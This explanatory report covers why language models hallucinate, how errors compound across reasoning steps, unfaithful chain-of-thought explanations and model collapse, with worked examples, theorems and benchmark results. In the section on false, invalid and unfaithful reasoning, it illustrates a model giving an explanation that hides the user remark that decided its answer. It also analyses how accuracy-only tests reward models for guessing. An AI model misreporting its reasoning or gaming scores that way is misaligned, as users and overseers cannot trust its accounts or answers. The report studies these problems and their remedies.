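# Hallucination, compounding errors and model collapse in language models

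## What do hallucination, compounding error, unfaithful reasoning and model collapse mean?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false. A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as true. *Compounding error* occurs when a model works through a problem in steps and an early mistake leads to errors in later steps. *Unfaithful reasoning* is a written explanation that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Model collapse* occurs when successive generations of models, each trained on text that earlier models produced, get progressively worse. These four problems can contribute to one another, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

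### How a model writes

A model handles text as *tokens*, short chunks of characters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as four pieces: D, EEP, SEE and K. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure then draws one token, usually at random and weighted by those probabilities, and appends it to the text. The model computes fresh probabilities for the longer text, and so on until the answer ends. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

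p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Sampling involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Each factor depends on everything before it, so the model's own words become input for its later words. A model can write "no, that was wrong" and continue differently, but in ordinary generation the wrong words remain in its input.

The probabilities come from training. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it assigns high probability to the text of a very large corpus. They do this by minimising the average of −log p(x) over the training texts x. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, and training raises the probability of those that receive a reward. The reward may reflect human preferences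 or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the result.

Models now generate some of the training text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a shift towards such *synthetic data* in fine-tuning. It also describes the spread of *distillation*, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a teacher.

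A model is *calibrated* when its probabilities match the frequencies of outcomes. In Kalai and colleagues' analogy, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. A model can be calibrated without being truthful. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the later journal version of the same work, gives the extreme example of a model that answers every question wrongly, with 0% confidence each time, and so has no calibration error.

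Many current models write intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they give a final answer. This can help a great deal. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out letter by letter in a long chain of thought, reliably gets such counts right.

### What counts as a hallucination

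The same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, but his birthday is in autumn. Each answer has the right form and shows no sign of doubt, which distinguishes a hallucination from a spelling mistake or gibberish. "I don't know" is not a hallucination, even if it is unhelpful, and neither is an invented character in a story the user asked for.

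A hallucination can contradict the prompt, the world, or both. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples. In one, a model is given an article stating that the American drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and its summary says the regulator rejected the vaccine. The summary contradicts the prompt, and also the world, since the regulator did approve the vaccine. Another example, "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885", contradicts the world because there was no such animal.

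The technical names for this pair are *intrinsic* and *extrinsic*, but sources define "extrinsic" differently. Kalai and colleagues use it for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of the field, uses it for content that a reader cannot verify against the source document. Under the survey's definition, a summary that adds a correct date missing from the article contains an extrinsic hallucination, so a count of extrinsic hallucinations may include true statements.

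"Faithful" is even more confusing because it has two meanings. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) divides hallucinations into those of *factuality* and those of *faithfulness*, where an unfaithful output departs from the user's instructions or from the supplied text. Research on chains of thought uses *faithfulness* to mean the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. A summary can be true to its article even if the model's account of how it wrote the summary is wrong. This report uses the second meaning from here on.

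### One question, one wrong hop

A two-hop question is about the smallest problem in which errors can compound, because answering it requires two facts in sequence. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) describes these questions in terms of three entities. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine", the source entity is the song *Imagine*, the bridge entity is John Lennon, and the target entity is Yoko Ono.

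One example is the question of who wrote *The Ferry at Low Water* and where that person studied. The novel and its author are invented. In this example, Margaret Oakes wrote it, and she studied in Leeds. The example uses an obscure book because models rarely make mistakes about facts that their training data repeat many times.

The model begins its chain of thought with "The author is". For the next words, it gives a probability of 40% to Joan Pettifer (a better-known novelist of the same period), 35% to Margaret Oakes, and the rest to other names. The sampler draws Pettifer. The text now reads "The author is Joan Pettifer", and the model continues from there. Pettifer studied in Durham and her life is well documented, so the model gives Durham a probability of 95%, and its final answer is Durham.

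The second hop was correct given the first. *Step accuracy*, the probability that a model carries out one step correctly whether or not the earlier steps were right, was high at that point, but the answer was still wrong. If the sampler had drawn Oakes, and the model had known her biography equally well, the answer would have been Leeds. Over many tries, such a model answers Leeds about 33% of the time (0.35 × 0.95) and Durham 38% of the time (0.40 × 0.95). The 40% may have been a well-calibrated estimate, but the sentence the model wrote expresses no doubt, and everything after it builds on that sentence.

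In their paper on *THOR*, a system for multi-hop questions, Ling, Xu and Sun (2026) call this pattern error accumulation, in which a mistake at one hop passes to the next and leads to a wrong final answer. They found that these early errors could persist undetected even in systems with some means of repair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, lists among the weaknesses of AI systems that simple errors can derail them during multi-step projects. In the Durham answer, the model only carries a mistake forward. *Self-conditioning* would be a further effect, in which the model's error rate rises because its context already contains its own errors.

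Models sometimes answer two questions correctly but fail a question that combines them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews work on this "compositionality gap", which means that a wrong answer to a two-hop question does not prove that the model would get either hop wrong on its own. Writing the steps down often helps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) offers a hypothesis about why, which it labels as speculation. Under this hypothesis, a model that learns "Russ's spouse is Hay" and, separately, "Hay was born in Showing" learns Hay as the output of one lookup and the input to another, and the internal representation it uses for the output may not work as an input. With a chain of thought, the model writes "Hay" and then reads it back as ordinary text.

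If that is correct, written reasoning is both useful and dangerous because writing the bridge down makes it available to the next step whether it is right or wrong, so the next step can use Joan Pettifer as easily as Margaret Oakes.

### False, invalid, unfaithful

Someone who sees only the final answer, "Durham", cannot tell what went wrong. The model wrote that the author is Joan Pettifer, that Pettifer studied in Durham, and that the author therefore studied in Durham. The first statement is a *false step*, but the logic is valid because the conclusion would follow if that statement were true.

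In the chain "The author is Margaret Oakes; Oakes was born in Leeds; so she studied in Leeds", the last step is an *invalid inference* even if both premises are true, because people leave home to study. It is still invalid if she did study in Leeds. A reader could catch the Pettifer error by checking a library catalogue, but catching this one requires checking whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

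An *unfaithful explanation* may have neither fault. Suppose the user adds, "I'm fairly sure it was Leeds", and this remark determines the model's answer. The model then writes that the author is Margaret Oakes, that Oakes studied in Leeds, and that the answer is therefore Leeds. The steps are true and the conclusion follows, but the explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out the remark that produced the answer. If the user had suggested Durham, the model would have answered Durham. The Pettifer chain is false but quite possibly faithful, since the wrong name did lead the model to Durham.

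*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that validity and faithfulness must be kept separate. It calls a trace valid if the reasoning is sound and the intermediate steps are correct. It recommends checking this mechanically where possible, such as by verifying the arithmetic or replaying the recorded actions of an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task). These checks establish whether the written steps are right, but researchers need different experiments to determine whether those steps produced the answer, because that depends on the model's computation.

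*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) calls a step *incoherent* when it relies on something the preceding steps do not supply. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no earlier step gives the 42, even if the sum is correct. The survey distinguishes this from *utility*, which is whether a step contributes to reaching the right answer. A remark about the novel's cover could be true but have no utility.

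### From one answer into the next model

The wrong answer about Oakes can end up in a later model's training data. The user might post it on a website about forgotten novels, where a developer's software later collects it for pretraining. Or a developer might have the model write thousands of questions and answers as synthetic data, and nobody might notice that the Durham answer is among them. Either way, the later model trains on the sentence "The author of *The Ferry at Low Water* studied in Durham" alongside whatever true sentences about Oakes exist. One false sentence would hardly matter for a famous book, but it could noticeably shift the model's probabilities for a book with only a handful of mentions.

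The later model may then answer "Durham" without any chain of thought or misstep of its own. Kalai and colleagues list this cause of error under the old label "garbage in, garbage out" and cite several studies in which models reproduced mistakes from their training data. They also mention an alternative definition of hallucination that covers only output with no basis in the training data or the prompt. Under that definition, the later model is not hallucinating when it repeats the Durham claim, because the claim is in its training data. Calling every plausible falsehood a hallucination avoids the odd result that an error stops being a hallucination once a model has been trained on it.

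Model collapse is a broader decline as models train on the output of their predecessors, so one inherited error does not amount to it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought the term to wide attention. Researchers disagree about what exactly has to decline, and *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 research papers. Some concern a model's average error on real data. Others concern the loss of the *tail*, the rare items of a distribution, such as an obscure novelist like Oakes.

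### Two separate loops

The example involves two separate feedback loops. Within a single answer, the model's output goes back into its context and affects the next token. This takes seconds or minutes and doesn't change the model's weights. Across generations, a model's output goes into a training set and affects the weights of a later model, which usually takes months. Either loop can occur without the other.

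If the user closes the chat and nobody trains on it, the Durham error compounds within one answer but doesn't affect later models. The error also doesn't depend on earlier models having polluted the training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that the pretraining objective would lead a model to produce some errors even if every sentence in its corpus were true.

The loop across generations can likewise run without any reasoning, and without any false statements. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a case that involves only numbers. Someone draws a sample from a bell curve, calculates the sample's mean and spread, draws a new sample from the curve with that mean and spread, discards the old sample, and repeats the process. Over many rounds, the spread shrinks towards zero and the mean drifts away from its starting value.

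Something similar could happen to Oakes without anyone writing a falsehood about her. Suppose a model writes only true sentences, most of them about famous novelists. A successor trained only on those sentences would find few mentions of Oakes, and the next model perhaps none. If asked who wrote *The Ferry at Low Water*, that last model would have to guess or say that it has no answer, and a guess could again introduce an error into its answer.

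Whether an error in an answer passes into a later model depends on how the developer filters answers before adding them to the training set. If the developer checks the Durham answer against a library catalogue and rejects it, the later model isn't trained on that mistake. If the developer keeps only the attempts that ended with the answer Leeds, the later model may answer questions about Margaret Oakes more accurately than the first one did.

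## Why do language models state falsehoods?

When the user asked who wrote *The Ferry at Low Water*, the model named Joan Pettifer, though it could have said it did not know. Kalai and colleagues give a two-part explanation for such answers in a September 2025 preprint and in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). The first part explains why pretraining produces some errors even when the corpus contains no false sentences. The second part concerns the tests developers use to compare models, nearly all of which score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, which builds such models.

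### From writing to judging

A program can learn to label photographs "cat" or "dog" from enough examples. Kalai and colleagues point out that if the labels were the pets' birthdays, the program would keep making errors however good the algorithm, because birthdays are essentially random. Their proof extends this limit on *classification*, the sorting of items into classes, to writing text.

Take a finite set of plausible texts and split it into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E. Now give the same model a second job, which the authors call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items come from the training data, which the proof assumes to be entirely true. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The model's own probabilities supply the verdicts: a text counts as "valid" if the model gives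 it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as "error" otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of wrong verdicts, then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the share of the training data those texts make up.

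The proof covers the two ways a verdict can be wrong. In the first, a false text passes as valid. It makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. In the second, true texts fall below the threshold. If they make up 30% of the training data, they add 15 percentage points to err_iiv. A calibrated model must also put about 30% of its own probability on texts below the threshold. The true texts there get very little of it, at most 1/|E| each and |V|/|E| in total, so nearly all of the 30% goes to false texts.

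The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as an example with birthdays shows. Suppose a person never appears in the corpus, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, ignoring for now the option of answering "I don't know". Every date then gets probability 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the true date is always misclassified as invalid and err_iiv is one half. The bound on the error rate is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

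The result depends on δ being small, and according to the paper, ordinary pretraining makes it so. Multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by some factor, then rescaling the total to 1, changes the training loss. At a factor of 1, the slope of the loss with respect to that factor has size δ. If δ is not zero, a slightly different factor would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. The argument needs only a model flexible enough to make this adjustment.

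### Facts that appear once

The reduction covers every kind of error, including those made because a model is too simple for its task. A *trigram* model, which predicts each word from the previous two, has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the "she" or "he" is too far back. It gets at least half of such cases wrong. Letter-counting errors in a model that reads tokens are of the same kind.

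Birthdays are a different matter, because no better model could work them out. For these the authors prove a more specific theorem about *arbitrary facts*. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list and independent of the answers to all other questions, and the training data sometimes contain "I don't know" in its place. Let N be the number of training examples. A question is a *singleton* if exactly one example answers it, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training algorithm whatever then produces a model with

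err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

|E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday. The 2 in the numerator is the number of valid replies (the right date and "I don't know"). The third term accounts for chance in the sampling of the training data and shrinks as N grows. As before, δ is miscalibration.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once (the singleton rate), and conclude that a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Their theorem, however, subtracts two corrections from that figure. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples, these are 0.5 points and a sampling term of 1.5 points, so the bound is about 18%. With one million examples, the sampling term rises to 11.8 points and the bound drops below 8%. With ten thousand, the bound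 is below zero and gives no information. The theorem also shows that some efficient algorithm produces a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, at most 20.1% with 100 million examples.

The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If 200 people have one mention each and ten celebrities have 80 each, the singleton rate is 200 out of 1,000, although 95% of the people are singletons. The theorem also does not imply that the model gets the singletons wrong. In the supplementary proofs to the *Nature* article, the algorithm that nearly meets the bound memorises every answer in the training data, including the singletons, and errs on the questions it never saw. The theorem uses singletons because the share of one-off items in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a net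 are the only ones of their species there, the next butterfly has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet in the net.

The training data contains no information about the answers to those unseen questions, so the true date can be treated as if it were drawn after training. Any fixed set of verdicts then does no better on average than a coin flip, which is wrong half the time. The factor of 2 in the reduction doubles this error, so these questions contribute their whole share to the error rate instead of half of it.

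This account partly fits real models. They rarely get capital cities wrong, because every large corpus repeats them many times, and the *Nature* article cites an empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. References to books and articles fit less well. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear repeatedly, yet models notoriously invent references. These extra errors don't refute a lower bound, but the singleton rate doesn't explain them. One suggested explanation is that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles.

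### Why hallucination is not inevitable

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates, which is consistent with the theorem. If the training data give an answer to 90% of birthday questions and the model answers none, its δ is 0.9 and the lower bound on its error rate falls to zero or below. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful example, a program that has a database of questions and a calculator and declines everything else. Such systems can avoid errors because they are not calibrated in the sense of δ, since they say "I don't know" far more often than it appears in the training text.

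The bound applies to calibrated base models, meaning models that have only been through pretraining. It doesn't set a minimum error rate for a finished chatbot, because later training can make a model less calibrated, as it did with GPT-4. However, the preprint cites theoretical work by other groups showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid responses.

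Adding "I don't know" to the training data would not be enough to prevent false statements either. The theorem already allows for abstentions in that data, and a calibrated model reproduces them as often as they occur there. Calibration does not ensure that they fall on exactly the questions the model cannot answer.

### How tests reward guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove such errors. The second half of the argument is about why some remain. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none, so always answering maximizes the model's expected score. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

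Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an honest "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

The remedy is an old one from school examinations: take points off for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. Answering is then worthwhile when

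p − (1 − p)L > 0

If L = t/(1 − t), multiplying both sides of the condition by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A test designer who wants answers only above a confidence of t should therefore deduct t/(1 − t) points per error, which is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9. For t = 0.75 the preprint gives a penalty of 2, but its formula yields 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds. The *Nature* text has the correct figure.

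Both versions propose stating the penalty for errors in the instructions (the preprint uses the term "confidence targets", the *Nature* article "open rubrics"), and doing so in the mainstream benchmarks instead of in a few special tests for hallucination. Neither version presents penalties themselves as a new idea. When the penalty is hidden, a developer has to guess how cautious a model should be. Stating it lets the same model guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is large, and the test measures whether it does.

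Models respond to instructions about how their answers will be scored. The *Nature* article compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Without a stated rubric, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest, while the older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so o4-mini ranked first by accuracy. When the instructions said that only correct answers earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining. It then got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, overtaking o4-mini, which got 20.2% right.

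The article's main experiment tests which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a safeguard. The safeguard is a consistency check in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The table gives the share of right answers.

| Model | No rubric | No rubric, with check | Told to guess | Told to guess, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
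| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 71% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 50% | 51% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 49% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 46% | 47% |

The check lowers every model's score under ordinary accuracy, so a developer who watches the leaderboard would leave it out. With an open rubric it helps, even when errors carry no penalty, though the no-penalty result is weaker evidence because the final column uses a different check. Abstaining makes no sense when errors aren't penalised, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers, which gave it a second chance at the question. The results with a penalty are more convincing. At a stated penalty of 1 point, the check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. All four models also scored higher with the check when the penalty of 1 was unstated, so much of the benefit comes from penalising errors at all. Without the check,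 all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, and would have done better by declining every question.

The study did not directly test whether leaderboards cause hallucination to persist, since it did not compare a model trained under open rubrics with an otherwise identical one trained under accuracy. The claim is an inference from incentives, and a plausible one, because developers advertise these scores. The study acknowledges that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that abstains well on request may still misjudge what an ordinary user wants. Web search helps with missing facts but doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing, a guess still scores at least as well as admitting ignorance.

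### Wrong answers about known facts

The singleton theorem concerns knowledge that the model lacks. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested for errors that remain when the model has the relevant knowledge. They wrote short biographies that fit two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose between them. They also asked about the relevant facts separately. Over 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models saw only the two names as options. Models made many of the errors even though they answered the separate questions correctly. In 500 everyday scenarios where one option was tempting but physically or practically impossible, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

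Their explanation is that the association more frequent in the training data overrides the one the prompt supports. The mathematics adds little support, because it assumes most of what it is meant to prove, namely that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates. The experiments are evidence against the simple view that models hallucinate only because they lack knowledge and guess. They do not undermine the reduction, since a model that misjudges which scientist fits a description is making a classification error. Because the models had to choose, the experiments did not measure how often they would have abstained.

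*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked inside models at the point where they either answer or abstain. It tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets that mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as a question about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. For the first token of each reply, the researchers subtracted the model's highest score for a token that begins an abstention from its highest score for a token that begins an answer. The sign of this difference matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

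The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did distinguish them to some extent, but it still favoured an answer on 27% of them on average. A model's components are arranged in layers, and each adds to a running total that produces the final scores. To find out why the margin favoured answering, the researchers attached an adjustable valve to each component and trained the valves to separate the two kinds of question, under pressure either to open them all or to close them all. The valves on a small group of components, 5.2% in the median model, did not follow this pressure. Within this group, the components that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers, while those that favour abstention mostly act later and often too weakly to reverse the accumulated preference for answering.

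Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold mostly exchanged one error for the other. It reduced unwarranted answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised unwarranted abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Removing the components that favour answering made the models answer *more* often, so these components also help to tell the two kinds of question apart. A small classifier that uses the whole group of components cut unwarranted abstentions to 12.7% and improved decisions overall. The study covers only unanswerable questions, and its models are far smaller than the leading ones. Its results fit the account of Kalai and colleagues, because the information needed to abstain is partly present but goes unused. However, the study does not show that tests or any other feature of training cause this pattern.

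### How often current models hallucinate

A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. Without a rubric, GPT-5-mini was wrong on 21% of all SimpleQA questions, 57% of those it tried to answer, and 25% of those it either got wrong or did not answer. For o4-mini, the same three figures are 77%, 79% and 97%.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that reports several such measures separately. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis, where the researchers work, keeps the results up to date. The test's net score counts right answers minus wrong ones on a scale from −100 to 100, with no penalty for declining. This corresponds to a penalty of 1 for wrong answers and a threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate estimates how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined, by dividing the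 wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

When *AA-Omniscience* launched in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero, and the best reached 4.8, so a program that declined every question would have beaten most of the models. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 28%, and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By September 2026, the best net score on the benchmark's page had risen to 44, for GPT-6 Astra. The lowest hallucination rate there was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards. A model that knows very little can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines to answer the questions it would get wrong.

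In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark. On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) implies that it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. That is roughly 69% of the questions it does not get right, a share known as the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

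Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 scores about 68 and Carbon about 59. If the same answers were marked with a 3-point penalty for each error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Carbon about 45. However, Fable 5.1 might decline more questions if the instructions stated that penalty.

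## Do small errors add up until long reasoning must fail?

Once the model had written "Joan Pettifer", a correct second hop could not save the answer. A longer chain offers more places for such a slip. In May 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued that this dooms autoregressive models, the kind that write token by token. Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays inside it is then

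P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts.

The algebra is right, so the dispute is about the formula's assumptions. These are that the error rate is the same at every token, that errors occur independently, and that later tokens cannot repair an earlier mistake.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

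Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make similar assumptions about steps instead of tokens and solve for length. If p is the step accuracy, a model completes H steps without error with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives the *horizon length*:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
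|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |

The last column supports LeCun's pessimism. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right can take only ten steps if the whole task has to succeed 99% of the time. But the growth in the horizon down each column supports optimism. For a small error rate e, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would barely change the score on a test made of single questions, yet it lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 138. Sinha and colleagues conclude that task length can grow exponentially even while gains in accuracy per step shrink.

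So even if all of LeCun's assumptions hold, the formula's limit on length depends on e. Developers can raise that limit by lowering e, either by training a better model or, in some tasks, by taking a vote among several answers at each step.

### A few risky tokens

The error rate varies from token to token. In the answer about *The Ferry at Low Water*, nearly all the risk of error came when the model chose an author. Once it had written "Joan", the surname was close to certain.

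Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a model on this observation. They divide the n tokens into k *key tokens*, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and the rest, which grammar and the nearby text largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

They assume that e_non approaches zero as context accumulates, so reliability depends mainly on how k grows with length. If k grows like the logarithm of n, the chance of success falls as a power of n. If k grows like the square root of n, the chance of success falls faster than that but more slowly than an exponential. If k stops growing, because even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of decisions, the chance of success levels off.

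The chance of a correct answer depends heavily on how many tokens are key. If a 10,000-token output has a 1% error rate on key tokens and no errors elsewhere, the answer is correct 82% of the time with 20 key tokens, 37% with 100 (the square root of 10,000), and about 0.01% with 900 (9% of the tokens).

Arbuzov and colleagues rely most on that 9% figure, which comes from a 2024 paper by Fang and colleagues. That paper compared how well a model predicts each token with a long context and with a short one, and found a large difference for about 9% of tokens in natural text. Arbuzov and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues, in which 96% of the attention weight in the model Llama-3 fell on about 1,000 of 100,000 tokens. Neither number measures how many tokens would ruin an answer if they were wrong. A digit in a sum may depend only on the line above it, yet an error in it can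 still ruin the answer. If the share stays fixed at 9%, k grows in proportion to n, which again gives exponential decay, with a smaller exponent. The milder forms of decay require the share to shrink as texts get longer, and the 9% figure is no evidence that it does.

The calculation cannot ignore the remaining tokens either. An error rate of one in 10,000 across the other 9,900 tokens would alone reduce success to 37% if each error were fatal. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their framework as "a synthesis, not a derivation" and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their model gives good reason to reject the assumption that every token carries the same risk, but it does not establish how fast reliability falls as reasoning gets longer.

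It also matters whether errors are independent, because errors that cluster in a few runs leave more runs without any. Suppose a model misreads the question in one run out of ten and then gets 10% of the steps in that run wrong, but makes no errors in the other nine. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but 90% of 100-step runs contain no errors, compared with 37% if errors were independent.

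### Getting back on track

LeCun's third assumption rules out the sentence "no, that was wrong" followed by a correct continuation. A simple model with two states, on track and off track, shows how much depends on this. At each step a run that is on track leaves it with probability e, and a run that is off track returns with probability r. If Aₙ is the probability of being on track after n steps, then

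Aₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)Aₙ + r(1 − Aₙ)

and, for a run that starts on track,

Aₙ = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

With r = 0 this is LeCun's formula. With any positive r, the probability of being on track levels off at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. If e is 1% and the model has a 10% chance of recovering from an error at each later step, it is on track 91% of the time in the long run. If r is also 1%, the long-run figure is 50%. If r is 0.1%, it is 9%, and after 100 steps the model is on track 39% of the time, only slightly more than the 37% for a model that never recovers.

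The outcome therefore depends on the ratio of recovery to error, and recovery is harder in real tasks than in this model for several reasons. Some mistakes are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file. An error in the last few steps leaves no time for repair. Also, r is unlikely to stay constant, since Sinha and colleagues found that a language model's own errors in its context make further errors more likely. This can make recovery harder, but it doesn't affect the chance of a flawless run, which has no earlier errors.

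### Errors that grow or shrink

An error in a calculation can also have a size. A slightly wrong intermediate value may make the result slightly wrong or wildly wrong, depending on how sensitive the later steps are. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measures this sensitivity with the *Jacobian*, a matrix that describes how the output of one step responds to small changes in an earlier one. The matrix's *spectral norm* is the largest factor by which it can multiply the size of such a change.

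Suppose first that each step depends only on the one before, with a stretching factor a, and that each step adds a fresh error of at most ε. After T steps the total error is at most

ε(1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1))

The total error never exceeds 5ε if a = 0.8, but it reaches about 45,000ε after 50 steps if a = 1.2. Long reasoning is stable only when a is below 1, because old errors then shrink at each step and the total stays bounded.

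This is more complicated in language models, because every earlier step remains in the input and an error can reach the end by many routes. Li and colleagues' amplification factor multiplies the norms along each route and adds up the products. Even if the norm from each step to every later step were only 0.1, their formula would allow an error to grow more than a thousandfold over 100 steps. Norms below one are enough to keep errors from growing when each step relies mainly on the one before it, but not in general.

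Li and colleagues prove stability for one-layer transformers (a small version of the architecture behind current language models) that learn to imitate gradient descent on linear and quadratic functions. Gradient descent approaches an answer by repeated small corrections, so in these cases the procedure shrinks earlier errors. They also fine-tuned three language models with one to two billion parameters to carry out graph algorithms, such as finding a shortest path, in up to six steps. The models did worse when fed their own steps instead of the correct ones, and this gap grew with the number of steps, as did the theoretical bound on it. For one model the bound was about 8 times the actual gap. For the other two it was between 100,000 and a million times too large, so it is useful for comparing trends but not for predicting when a chain will fail.

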